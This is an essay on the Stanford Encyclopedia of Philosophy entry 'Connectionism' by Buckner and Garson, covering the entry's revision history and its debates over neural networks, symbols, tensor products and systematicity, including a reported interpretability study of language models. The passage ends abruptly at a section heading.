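# The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy Entry "Connectionism" by Cameron Buckner and James Garson

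## The entry, its authors, its versions and its readers

Connectionism is a research programme in cognitive science. Its adherents explain cognitive abilities, such as recognising a face or forming the past tense of a verb, with artificial neural networks, which are simplified models of the brain made of simple units joined by weighted connections. The programme flourished between about 1980 and 1995, and it interested philosophers because it seemed to offer an alternative to the view that the mind is a digital computer operating on symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* surveys the programme and the philosophical debate over it. James Garson published the first version in May 1997. Cameron Buckner joined him for the revision of August 2019, which added a long section on deep learning, the training of networks with many layers between input and output.

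The Stanford Encyclopedia is a free online reference work that philosophers at Stanford University launched in 1995. Specialists write and sign the entries, other specialists referee them, and the editors ask authors to revise as their subjects develop. Four times a year the editors also store a fixed, dated copy of the whole work, so people can cite a text that will not change, such as the Spring 2014 edition. The archive is especially useful for "Connectionism" because the entry's page doesn't show which of the two authors wrote which passage, and readers can see what the entry said before Buckner became a co-author only by comparing the old copies.

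Garson, a logician and philosopher of mind, made his career at the University of Houston and also wrote the encyclopedia's entry on modal logic. He took part in the dispute over connectionism in the 1990s, with papers including "Cognition without Classical Architecture" and "Syntax in a Dynamic Brain". In the encyclopedia's 1997 text he listed a forthcoming paper of his own among three rebuttals of the best-known argument against connectionism. By 2002 he had replaced his name on that list with those of other critics. Buckner came to the subject through deep learning. His "Empiricism without Magic" (2018) defends the idea that deep networks can form abstract categories from particular perceptions, as empiricist philosophers thought the mind does. He developed the argument into a book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023). He was also at Houston when the revision appeared, and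 has since moved to the University of Florida. So both authors lean towards networks, though they give the critics a good deal of space.

### Units, weights and learning

Each unit in a network has an activation and each connection has a weight, both of which are numbers. The weight represents the strength of a synapse and can be negative, in which case it inhibits the receiving unit. A receiving unit's activation is the sum of each sender's activation multiplied by the weight of its connection. If two senders both have activation 1 and their weights are 0.8 and −0.3, the sum is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

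Most models then pass this sum through an activation function, which either squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 or sets it to zero unless it reaches some threshold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, a separate survey, gives an example with a threshold of 0.65, where a sum of 0.7 switches the unit on. Our sum of 0.5 would leave it off. Since all the units do much the same simple sum, a network's abilities depend mostly on its weights.

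Units usually come in layers. Input units receive the data, output units deliver the result, and hidden units sit in between. Some simple tasks require hidden units. For example, a network might have two inputs connected directly to one output, which switches on when the weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold *t*. If the output must switch on only when exactly one input is on, each weight must exceed *t*, so their sum must exceed 2*t*. But the sum cannot exceed *t*, because the output must stay off when both inputs are on. Both conditions can hold only if *t* is negative, and it cannot be, because the output must also stay off when both inputs are off. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limitation famous in 1969, and a layer of hidden units removes it.

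In a feed-forward network, activation flows only from input to output. A recurrent network also has connections that loop back, which give it a rudimentary memory of what came before.

The weights of a large network are set by training rather than by hand. Training usually starts with random weights. The network is given an example whose correct output is known, its output is compared with the correct one, and every weight is changed slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. For a connection into an output unit, the change in weight is simply the product of a small learning rate, the error and the sending unit's activation. If the output in the example above should have been 1, and thresholds are ignored, the error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight rises by 0.05, to 0.85 and −0.25, and the next sum is 0.6, which is a little closer to 1.

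Hidden units are harder to train because the training examples contain no correct values for them. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the output to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to the total error. Training may take hundreds of thousands of rounds. If it goes well, the network also gives good answers for inputs outside the training set, which researchers call generalisation. In Garson's example, a network trained to sort photographs of men and women may also sort new faces correctly. Much of the philosophical argument is about how far such generalisation can extend.

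### Classicism and connectionism

Classicism is the view that thinking is the rule-governed manipulation of structured symbols, as in a digital computer. Garson and Buckner contrast it with connectionism in how information is stored and processed. Classicists hold that the mind stores information in strings of symbols, like data in a computer's memory or words on paper, and produces one string after another by following a program. Connectionists hold that information is stored non-symbolically in the weights, and is processed as graded activity spreads and settles across many units at once.

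This contrast conflates a network's weights with its activity. The weights store what the network has learned and stay fixed while it works. The pattern of activity across the units changes from moment to moment and more plausibly corresponds to a passing thought. Later in the entry, Garson discusses representation mostly in terms of activity.

The two views also conflict less than they seem to. Implementational connectionists hold that the brain's network carries out a symbolic program, so both descriptions of the mind are true, much as we can accurately describe a computer by its circuits or by its software. They aim to find out how neurons could provide the machinery that symbols need. Radical connectionists hold that symbolic processing is a mistaken account of the mind and that we should abandon it. They point to things that networks do naturally and classical programs do badly. For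 instance, a damaged network usually gives somewhat worse answers, while a damaged conventional computer tends to stop working altogether.

Hybrid designs make the distinction even less clear. Risto Miikkulainen built a system from several network modules, one of which serves as a memory for the others. The system resembles a classical processor, with separate places for storing "words" and working on them. Garson concluded that the presence of symbols in the brain may be a matter of degree. That seems right, and it makes the radical position harder to state than it was in 1997, because radicals now have to say how much symbol-like structure their view allows.

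### From eight sections to eleven

The first version went online on 18 May 1997, and Garson modified it on 29 July that year. It had eight unnumbered sections. Four covered what networks are, how they learn, and where they do well or badly. The other four covered the philosophical topics of representation, classicism and connectionism, systematicity (the fact that people who can think some thoughts can also think structurally related ones), and whether connectionism undermines folk psychology, our everyday way of explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires.

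The encyclopedia's copy of 5 November 2002 has nine numbered sections, including a new one on whether similarities between patterns of activity could give brain states their meaning. Garson also added a paragraph on recurrent networks and rewrote his treatment of systematicity. The 2007 copy still has nine sections, but he had moved the dispute with classicism ahead of the discussion of representation, which is the better order for a newcomer. Most of the new material was on the philosophical debate, including Robert Hadley's grades of systematicity, Kent Johnson's complaint that the whole debate is misguided, and William Ramsey's doubt that talk of representations explains anything about how a network behaves.

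By the spring 2014 copy, the parts on how networks work had changed little, apart from a new paragraph on networks that mimic how infants learn simple artificial grammars. A larger revision, made some time between spring 2014 and spring 2016, added the passage on hybrid designs, a few lines on Hebbian learning (a rule that strengthens connections between units active at the same time), and a tenth section, on predictive coding. It also left the old sentence introducing backpropagation in the same paragraph as the new one meant to replace it, so readers are told twice that the method is widely used and needs a training set.

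Predictive coding is a family of models in which the higher levels of a network send predictions to the lower levels, which send back only the difference between the prediction and the input. The network learns by reducing that difference, and some advocates think that perception, reasoning and action all work this way. Garson found the models promising for vision but saw no convincing evidence that the brain's anatomy contains the mechanism they require. The 2019 revision kept this assessment unchanged.

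The date of the 2019 revision, 16 August, appears in the entry's own date line, which a Chinese repost called *联结主义* ("Connectionism") reproduces. Deep learning became the eleventh section. Elsewhere the additions are smaller:

- a passage on whether the success of learning networks counts against innate knowledge;
- a paragraph on learning rules that a brain might plausibly follow;
- a 2018 experiment on systematicity by João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake;
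- a new example of learning from a single case, in which a child who hears the name "Segway" once knows what a Segway is. It replaced an animal that never again touches a food that made it ill.

In the paragraph on learning rules, Garson and Buckner reply to an objection that has been in the entry since 1997. Backpropagation needs signals to run backwards through the network, and it is far from clear that the brain has the right kind of connections for this. They cite several ways around the problem. Randall O'Reilly devised an algorithm in 1996 that approximates backpropagation without its implausible features. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) replaced the error signal computed for each neuron with a randomised one. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2017) changed weights according to the relative timing of neurons' spikes. The original objection remains unedited in the preceding paragraph,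 so a reader who stops there will get only the 1997 view.

It is fairly certain that these passages date from 2019 and not from a small update in between, because a later archived copy that still ends with predictive coding has none of the key works (Loula, O'Reilly, Lillicrap and Bengio) in its bibliography. The deep learning section cites two of Buckner's own papers and is very probably his work. There is no evidence of who wrote the shorter additions.

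Comparing the versions also shows what did not change. In 1997 Garson wrote that the classical view had dominated "the last thirty years". The figure was forty by 2007 and still forty in 2019. The three showcase models, which learned to pronounce English text, past tenses and a small grammar respectively, date from 1986 to 1991 and have been the same since the first version. Since 2002 the entry has included a remark that connectionists avoid recurrent connections because little is understood about training them. This was badly out of date by 2019, when engineers routinely trained recurrent networks, and that year's revision added an experiment by Loula and colleagues that used them. The deep learning section also refers readers to section 6 for a discussion of innateness that is in section 5.

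In the 2016 copy, Garson ended his account of systematicity by calling it incomplete "and no doubt, biased". The 2019 text still calls the account incomplete but omits the mention of bias.

Parts of the entry are much older than the 2019 date at the head of the page. The definitions of classicism and connectionism, and most of the material on subsymbolic representation, are lightly edited versions of what Garson wrote in 1997. A scholar who cites Buckner and Garson (2019) for either is in effect citing a text from before deep learning. A copy stored in June 2026 still had the 2019 text, so the section on deep learning had by then gone almost seven years without revision, in a field where two years is a long time.

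### A neighbouring survey, and the entry's readers

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also has an entry on connectionism, which gives more of the field's history. It begins in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that networks of neuron-like units can perform logical calculations. It then covers the single-layer networks of the 1960s (perceptrons), Minsky and Papert's critique, the loss of research funding that followed, and the revival of 1986. Garson and Buckner cover almost none of this. The Internet Encyclopedia entry also gives formulas for the learning rules, which Garson and Buckner only describe, and has a section on researchers who try to do without inner representations. But its table of contents lists neither predictive coding nor deep learning.

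The two surveys also differ in their verdicts. The Internet Encyclopedia concludes in its last section that connectionist techniques spread so widely that the label "connectionist" no longer distinguished anyone. Garson and Buckner call deep learning connectionism's "new wave". Whether deep learning counts as connectionism depends on whether connectionism is a set of techniques or a claim about the mind, since engineers can train a network to translate text without having any view about how people think.

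There is little evidence about the entry's readers. PhilArchive, an open archive linked to the PhilPapers index of philosophical writing, showed 26 citations in a copy stored in November 2025. Garson and Buckner report more than 3,000 for the 1988 paper by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn that started the systematicity debate. The count of 26 probably understates the entry's use. It belongs to the record of the 2019 version, so it presumably excludes citations of earlier versions, and people tend to use an encyclopedia to learn about a subject and then cite the works it led them to. The total also doesn't show which of the entry's claims the citing works relied on, which would be more interesting to know.

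Evidence of the entry's use outside journals is scattered. A faculty website at Kutztown University in Pennsylvania has a copy of the 1997 text, apparently as reading for a class, with a note that its links to other sites do not work. The Chinese repost, on the programmers' site CSDN, includes a machine translation below the English, with a warning that nobody has checked it, so the entry has at least some readers who write software.

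Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, wrote the only published reaction to the revision that gives reasons. He called it "a much-needed revision", singled out the material on deep learning, and wrote that subsymbolic representation and distributed processing had been key to his own thinking. He also recommended the section on connectionists and classicists, the core of which predates the revision by twenty-two years, to anyone who follows current debates in education.

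## Symbols, distributed patterns and what counts as a representation

To decide between implementational and radical connectionism, we need to know what a symbol in a network would look like. This is hard to say because a trained network contains only lists of numbers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Garson and Buckner describe some hybrid systems whose designers arranged the numbers to function as symbols. Besides Miikkulainen's modules, they mention Paul Smolensky's tensor products (1990), which store symbolic information at known "locations" in a pattern of activity, and Chris Eliasmith's semantic pointers (2013), which serve a similar purpose in very large models. Both can keep track of which value belongs to which variable, as a computer program does. Garson and Buckner don't say how to measure the degree to which such a system, or a brain, is symbolic.

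### Local, distributed and subsymbolic codes

A local representation uses one unit for each item. The usual example is the grandmother neuron, an imaginary brain cell that fires when you think about your grandmother. A distributed representation codes an item as a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps code many items. Garson and Buckner say there is good evidence that thoughts of grandmothers are distributed over relatively large parts of the cortex.

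NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained in 1987 to pronounce English text, has a local code for its input and a distributed code for its output. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) uses it to explain the difference. The input is a letter and the three letters on each side of it. Each of the seven positions has its own pool of units, with one unit per letter, so this code is local. The output is a speech sound, coded over units for phonetic features. For the vowel in "we", the units for "front", "tensed" and "high-frequency" have activity 1, while those for "back", "stop" and "nasal" have activity 0. Each output unit helps to code many sounds, so this code is distributed.

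The designers chose those two codes, but the hidden units' code came from training. That code was also distributed. Consonants produced one characteristic pattern across all the hidden units and vowels produced another, and no single hidden unit stood for either.

Garson and Buckner call distributed representations subsymbolic, meaning that the smallest parts of such a pattern, the activities of single units, don't stand for anything a symbol would stand for. This fits NETtalk's hidden units but not its output units, one of which stands for "nasal", an ordinary term in phonetics. So a code can be distributed without being subsymbolic in their sense. Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) had set a weaker condition, that units stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use in a task. NETtalk's output units probably meet this condition, since most people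 read aloud without thinking about nasals.

Distributed codes cope well with damage, but philosophers are more interested in the fact that similar items can have similar patterns. A pattern's own properties can therefore carry some information about what it represents, whereas the firing of a single unit is as arbitrary as a word. In a symbolic system, the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its simplest symbols, which leaves the puzzle of where those symbols get their meanings. Garson and Buckner think connectionists can avoid the puzzle because distributed codes have no simplest symbols. Every representation is a pattern over all the units, they argue, so there is no principled way to tell simple representations from complex ones. Tensor products suggest that that claim is too strong.

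### Van Gelder's test and a worked example

According to the language of thought hypothesis, mental representations have sentence-like structure, with parts that recur in different combinations. Garson and Buckner take their test for such a language from the philosopher Tim van Gelder. He held that in a language of thought, tokening a complex representation (producing an actual instance of it) means tokening its parts, just as you can't write "John loves Mary" without writing "John". In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, he distinguished this way of building complex representations, which he thought essential to classicism, from another that is characteristic of connectionist models.

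Smolensky developed the best-known connectionist method for representing structure, in response to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's charge that networks cannot do so adequately. The simplest way to combine two patterns of activity is to add them, but a sum doesn't record who did what to whom. Suppose the pattern for John is (1, 1) and the pattern for Mary is (1, −1). Adding them gives (2, 0) for both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

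Smolensky solves this by giving patterns to the roles as well as to the names that fill them. Here the agent role (the one who loves) is (1, 1), and the patient role (the one who is loved) is (1, −1). The agent role can have the same numbers as John because names and roles use separate sets of units. We bind a name to a role by multiplying every number in the name by every number in the role. This gives a grid of four numbers, each of which is the activity of one "binding unit". We then add the grids for the two names. The table lists each grid's top row, then its bottom row.

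| Sentence | Agent's grid | Patient's grid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| Mary loves John | (1, 1), (−1, −1) | (1, −1), (1, −1) | (2, 0), (0, −2) |

The two sentences now have different codes, and we can get the names back from them. To find the agent of "John loves Mary", we multiply each row of the sum by the agent pattern. The top row gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2. The agent pattern multiplied by itself gives 2, so we halve the result (2, 2) to get (1, 1), which is John. The same steps on the other sentence give (2, −2) and then (1, −1), which is Mary. The patient doesn't affect the result because the agent and patient patterns multiply to zero (1 × 1 + 1 × −1 = 0). A network can do this with one layer of connections whose weights are all 0.5.

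The example leaves out "loves", which is the same in both sentences. Adding it would require a third role, and exact recovery would then need role patterns at least three numbers long. The number of units in the grid is the length of a name pattern times the length of a role pattern, so the method can require many units. It allows nesting, because a finished grid can fill a role in a larger structure. For example, the grid for "John loves Mary" can serve as the first half of "John loves Mary and Mike hates John". If a structure is too large for the network, recovery gets gradually less accurate.

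### Does the code have parts?

A tensor product isn't a sentence in a language of thought by van Gelder's test. Neither (1, 1) nor (1, −1) appears in the grid (2, 0), (0, 2), so we have tokened the whole without tokening "John" or "Mary". Garson and Buckner add that networks can process such codes correctly without first extracting the parts, and they cite an experiment by David Chalmers (1990). We can do the same in our example by reversing the sign of the right-hand column, which gives (2, 0), (0, −2) and turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". This operation swaps agent and patient for any two names, and the names never appear in the process. Garson and Buckner conclude that networks seem to be counterexamples to the idea that thinking requires a language of thought, though they say the matter is still in dispute.

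Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997), they defined a classical part almost exactly as van Gelder did, so the two sides agreed on the test but disagreed about what follows from failing it. Fodor and McLaughlin said that tensor products only represent structure without having any. They argued that because the parts are not there when the network runs, they can't cause anything and so can't explain why thought respects structure. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor discussed Smolensky's later suggestion that the patterns encode classical trees whose structure explains the facts "acausally". Fodor thought this seemed to claim the explanatory benefit of classical structure without giving that structure a causal role.

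The charge has some merit. We would also get the grid (2, 0), (0, 2) by binding (2, 0) to a role (1, 0) and (0, 2) to a role (0, 1), so the numbers alone don't determine what the parts are. But the connections that use the grid can. If later units respond to the agent pattern and not to those other roles, then John's being the agent affects the network's behaviour. Whether a given network works this way has to be tested by experiment. As Aydede points out, Fodor and McLaughlin gave little argument that only explicit parts could affect behaviour in this way.

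Aydede also rejected the test itself. In his view, a language of thought needs only complex representations that are built systematically from simpler ones, and processes that respond to how those representations are built. The physical layout of the parts doesn't matter. He compares this to a system of logic, which stays the same in any notation, provided we can always work out which sentences a complex sentence was built from. If tensor products do what Smolensky hoped, they are a new kind of language of thought. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* also defends the language of thought hypothesis against the supposed counterexamples, but rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's own argument for it.

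Aydede seems right that layout is a poor test, since nobody would say that a computer stops using symbols when it compresses its files. But on his definition, van Gelder's counterexamples count as using symbols. Garson and Buckner call the layout test widely accepted and don't mention Aydede's objection.

Smolensky did not want to be an implementational connectionist. He wrote that a network that merely ran a symbolic program might be faster and tolerate more faults, but would be just as brittle as the program. He wanted to describe information symbolically but process it in a connectionist way, with many soft constraints competing at once instead of rules applied step by step.

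### Do the representations explain anything?

William Ramsey (1997) argued more generally that describing a network's patterns as representations plays no part in a legitimate explanation of what the network does. An engineer could calculate NETtalk's output from its weights without mentioning vowels. Garson and Buckner note that people could use Ramsey's point to argue either for a new, non-classical account of the mind or that connectionism is inadequate because psychology needs explanations in terms of representations. Daniel Haybron (2000) replied that there is plenty of room for representations to help explain what even radical networks do. The engineer's calculation is not a strong reason to doubt Haybron, because we can also predict a pocket calculator's output from its circuits, and it is still true and useful to say that it added two numbers.

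Philosophers have disagreed about what in a network does the representing. When a trained network processes many inputs, the activation patterns in its hidden units tend to fall into clusters, as NETtalk's do for consonants and vowels. Nicholas Shea (2007) proposed that these clusters are the representations. On his account, the relationships between clusters carry the content, rather than any single pattern or the set of units. This lets us compare the contents of networks with different numbers of units. The clusters also help cause the output, as Ramsey's opponents need representations to do.

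Terence Horgan and John Tienson accepted representations but rejected rules. They thought brains follow "soft laws", regularities that hold approximately and have exceptions no one could list. Kenneth Aizawa (1994) objected that if we can describe a network in terms of representations, we can always equip it with hard rules at that level. Marcello Guarini (2001) answered that such rules have little to do with the kind of rule-following that helps us model thinking. Guarini's answer is convincing if the rules amount to a very long list of cases, because such a list would fit any behaviour without explaining it.

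### Meaning as similarity, and the fate of belief

If similar things have similar patterns, perhaps brain states get their meaning from these similarities. Fodor and Ernest Lepore (1992) objected that people's brains differ in how many neurons they have and how these connect, so it is unclear how to compare a pattern in one brain with a pattern in another. They also argued that even a good measure of similarity wouldn't explain what a theory of meaning should, such as which things a word refers to and when a sentence is true.

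Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell (2000) answered the objection about different brains by comparing the distances between patterns within each network, rather than the patterns themselves. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "car" in both networks, their patterns are similar to that extent, even if the networks have different numbers of units. Using this measure, they found that networks with different structures develop strongly similar patterns when trained on the same task. The objection about reference and truth still stands, though Buckner and Garson report that most supporters of similarity reject the standard theory's requirements and hope to replace it.

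Francisco Calvo Garzón (2003) pointed out the further problem of collateral information. You and I know different things about our grandmothers, including their names, looks and characters. If everything we know about grandmothers helps to define the concept, our patterns will be far apart even though we both understand the word. Laakso and Cottrell's result doesn't help much here, because their networks had learned the same task, while people lead different lives. Garson and Buckner leave the problem open and say, fairly, that classical theories of concepts haven't solved it either.

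Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon (1991) used networks to argue against folk psychology. They claimed that certain feed-forward networks perform simple cognitive tasks even though nothing in them could correspond to a belief, a desire or a plan. If the brain works like that, beliefs are no more real than the celestial spheres of ancient astronomy. One reply is that feed-forward networks are too weak to explain even short-term memory, so the absence of beliefs in them shows little about brains. Barbara Von Eckardt (2005) replies that even these networks may have features corresponding to beliefs. The argument also works best against the view that a belief is a string of symbols in the head, which many philosophers don't hold.

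### Looking for tensor products in language models

All these disputes would be easier to settle if someone could check whether trained networks contain symbolic structure that nobody built in. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, August 2026) reports a check for one such structure, the tensor product. Smolensky is one of the paper's four authors.

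They first guess which roles a network uses, such as each word's position in a sentence. They then train a second, much simpler model whose codes are tensor products by design, followed by a transformation that can stretch, rotate and shift the result. Training adjusts the name patterns, role patterns and transformation until the codes match the original network's as closely as possible. Finally, they replace the original network's codes with the imitations and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

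The method's successes are informative because it can fail. In ten small networks trained to reverse lists of letters, imitations that recorded each letter's position from both ends gave the right output at least 99.98% of the time. Imitations that ignored order did badly, as did those that identified each letter's role by its neighbours, even though they had 729 possible roles, compared with 21 in the successful scheme. Across four network designs and three tasks, the lowest average for the two-ended scheme was 97.3%.

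McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence from the pattern each model produces for its final full stop. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was perfect with both the real patterns and the imitations. For complicated sentences it did better with the imitations. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy was 71% with the real patterns and 96% with the imitations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real patterns are noisy versions of a tensor product, and that the imitation removes the noise. The roles that best fit these sentences recorded word order, not grammar, so the structure was more like a numbered list than a syntax tree.

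A separate decoder can't show that the language model itself uses the structure, so the researchers also gave GPT-OSS six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and grammar. They replaced its patterns for the varying parts of the input with imitations in every layer, then let it answer. With roles designed for each task, the largest gap between its normal accuracy and its accuracy with the imitations was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

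They also edited parts of the patterns. For −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the code for 3 in its role and added the code for 8, which should change the model's answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved a word to a new role, so that GPT-OSS behaved as if "The economists stopped the polite tourists" had been about polite economists. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%. This is strong evidence against Ramsey's doubt, at least for these tasks, because the researchers used a claim about what the patterns represent to predict how the model's behaviour would change. It also partly answers Fodor and McLaughlin, since changing a part that is not explicit anywhere changed the output.

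McCoy and colleagues tested whether a network builds its code for a pairing such as "scientist as subject" from a code for "scientist" and a code for "subject", or memorises a separate code for each pairing. They withheld some pairings when training the imitation model and then tested it on them. If the codes had no reusable parts, the imitation model could only match the leftover words to roles at random, and with three unfamiliar pairings it would be right one time in six. It did clearly better than that for almost all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic. The language models were trained on ordinary text with nothing withheld, so the result shows that their codes have reusable parts but leaves open whether the models could handle a word in a role that was new to them.

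The findings are awkward for radical connectionism, because training produced something very like symbols in networks that weren't given any. They don't quite support the implementational view either, since a true symbol system would have responded correctly to every edit. McCoy and colleagues favour Smolensky's 1988 position, which they call limitivism. It holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but only ever realise them approximately. The closest position in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is the suggestion that symbolic processing is a matter of degree, and the accuracy of the imitations and edits is a rough measure of that degree.

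A radical connectionist could answer in several ways. Language models are not brains, and they learn from far more text than any child hears, all of it shaped by people who already use language. The researchers also chose tasks that a simple symbolic program could do perfectly, and supplied the roles themselves. Probably the best answer is that the researchers found structured codes but didn't look for the step-by-step rules that classicists say operate on them, so Horgan and Tienson could accept every result and keep their soft laws. A radical who still trusts van Gelder's test could even claim that the language models are counterexamples to the language of thought, because their codes, if they are tensor products, don't contain their parts explicitly. On Aydede's definition, however, the same codes would supply half of what a language of thought requires, and the edits are some evidence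 for the other half.

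## Systematicity: the argument, the replies and the tests

Whether networks contain symbols matters partly because of an argument in Fodor and Pylyshyn's "Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture" (1988). The argument starts from systematicity, the fact that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others of related structure. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Buckner and Garson add examples from reasoning and learning. Anyone who can infer P from "P and (Q and R)" can also infer it from "P and Q", and anyone who can learn to prefer a red cube to a green square can also learn to prefer a green cube to a red square.

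The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human thought is systematic. There are no "punctate" minds, which could think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John.
2. This is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind's basic design should explain it.
3. Classicism explains it. If the thought that John loves Mary consists of symbols for John, loving and Mary, anyone who can think it already has everything needed to think that Mary loves John.
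4. Connectionism doesn't explain it, unless the network implements a classical system. Nothing about networks as such ensures that one that can represent John loving Mary can also represent the reverse.
5. So the mind is classical, and the brain's network is at most the machinery that runs it.

An older argument for symbols started from the claim that people can understand infinitely many sentences. As Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, the argument from systematicity assumes less, because we can agree that there are no punctate minds (minds that can understand one sentence but not closely related ones) without believing that anyone has infinite abilities.

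Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can behave systematically, because a network can mimic a computer's circuits and then do whatever the computer does. But they claimed that networks can be systematic only by implementing symbols, and that connectionism doesn't explain why systematic minds are the rule. Building a systematic network without symbols would refute the first claim but not the second. *Systematicity redux* presents the problem as a dilemma. If connectionists can't explain systematicity, their theory is inadequate, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they have no alternative to offer.

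### Does the argument prove too much?

In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) objects to premise 4. Fodor and Pylyshyn's detailed case for it starts with a network that has one unit per concept, and so switches on the same units for "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl". They assert that nothing changes if the representations are distributed. If that were right, no network could tell the two sentences apart, not even one that implements a classical program. But some networks obviously can, and so can brains. Chalmers traces the mistake to the assumption that each concept has a fixed place in the network. In a distributed code, the pattern for John can change with John's role in the sentence, as it does in tensor products.

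On another reading, which Garson and Buckner leave out, the argument is that only systems with classical parts can combine meanings properly. It then applies to all non-classical systems, but not to networks that implement classical programs. Chalmers replies that Fodor and Pylyshyn are assuming what they needed to prove. His objection is effective against the claim that networks need symbols. It is much weaker against the complaint that networks don't explain systematicity, since, as he says himself, distributed codes allow compositional meaning without guaranteeing it.

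Fodor and McLaughlin's 1990 reply to Smolensky centred on the objection that connectionism does not guarantee systematicity. We can train a network to be systematic, but we can also train one to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", so they considered a systematic network a lucky accident. They demanded that systematicity follow from a theory with nomic necessity, that is, as a matter of natural law. Hadley doubted that any existing connectionist system would meet this standard better than Smolensky's.

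Classical systems don't meet this demand either. Aizawa, Matthews and Hadley pointed out in 1997 that a programmer can write symbolic rules that accept "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". Buckner and Garson conclude that both sides need further assumptions to explain systematicity, and that nobody has made a convincing case for a weaker demand that classical systems meet and networks don't.

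Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) make something close to such a demand in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, arguing that symbolic systems are systematic by default. Suppose a system has symbols for Ann, Bill and Claire, and a rule that any of them can fill any place in "x introduced y to z". It can then represent all 27 combinations. To prevent it from representing "Bill introduced Ann to Claire", we would have to divide the names into two classes and write a rule that allows only Ann as x. This would make the system more complicated, and we would need a reason for the complication. A network can be unsystematic without any such addition.

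So classicists have a slight advantage, and Garson and Buckner's verdict is a little generous to connectionists. But classicists still have to assume that evolution or learning favours the simple rule, and some want a stronger guarantee of systematicity. Phillips and Wilson (2014) used category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to specify which symbolic systems must be systematic.

Connectionists can also appeal to simplicity. A language with 100 names has 10,000 sentences of the form "x loves y", and a network too small to store 10,000 separate answers has to use a more compact method, such as reusable codes for the names. But the classicist can derive systematicity from one short rule, while the connectionist has to train networks and see what they do.

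Kent Johnson (2004) attacked premise 1, arguing that careful definitions of systematicity are either trivial or false. Idioms are a problem for such definitions, because someone who knows that "the cat is out of the bag" means that a secret is known would have little idea what "the bag is out of the cat" means. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted idioms as exceptions, as Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) note in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*. But if we exclude every exception by definition, we are left with the trivial claim that people understand the related sentences that they understand. Johnson's objection is a good reason to distrust general definitions, but connectionists still have to explain the fact about John and Mary.

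### Hadley's grades

Much of the later work concerns what a network would have to do to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. In 1994 Hadley proposed grades of systematicity based on how a new sentence differs from the training sentences. The table gives a simple example of each.

| Grade | In training | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John", "Mary loves Jim" | "Mary loves John" |
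| Quasi-systematic | "Jim knows that John loves Mary", "Mary loves John" | "Jim knows that Mary loves John" |
| Strong | "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" | "Mary loves John" |

Weak systematicity requires the network to handle new sentences in which every word has already appeared in the same grammatical position. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences inside sentences, if the word has appeared in the same position in a simple sentence. Strong systematicity requires the network to handle a word in a new position, as in the example, where "Mary" has never been a subject. Garson and Buckner also distinguish three grades, but they omit quasi-systematicity and add strong semantical systematicity, which requires the network to get the meaning right as well as the grammar.

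Networks achieved weak systematicity early, but claims to have gone further were disputed. Niklasson and van Gelder wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) that it was generally unclear whether the models already proposed met the challenge. They claimed that their own model was strongly systematic, but Hadley called it a borderline case at best. Hadley and Hayward's 1997 model also handled meaning, but Hadley admitted that it might have a classical architecture.

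Jansen and Watter (2012) combined a simple recurrent network with self-organising maps, which group similar inputs without being given the right answers. They also changed the network's input by giving each word a code for sensory and motor features of the thing it stands for. The trained networks very accurately distinguished the grammatical features of sentences made of words that had never appeared in training. The codes might have conveyed grammatical categories indirectly, since words for things that move by themselves tend to be subjects. Jansen and Watter replied that a child who learns a new word can usually see those features too.

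That defence is fair for "dog" but weaker for "belief" or "because". Their approach could also help explain systematicity, because if all children get the same cues from the world, those cues might be part of why they all become systematic. Garson and Buckner draw the related lesson that no architecture will solve the problem alone.

### The experiment added in 2019

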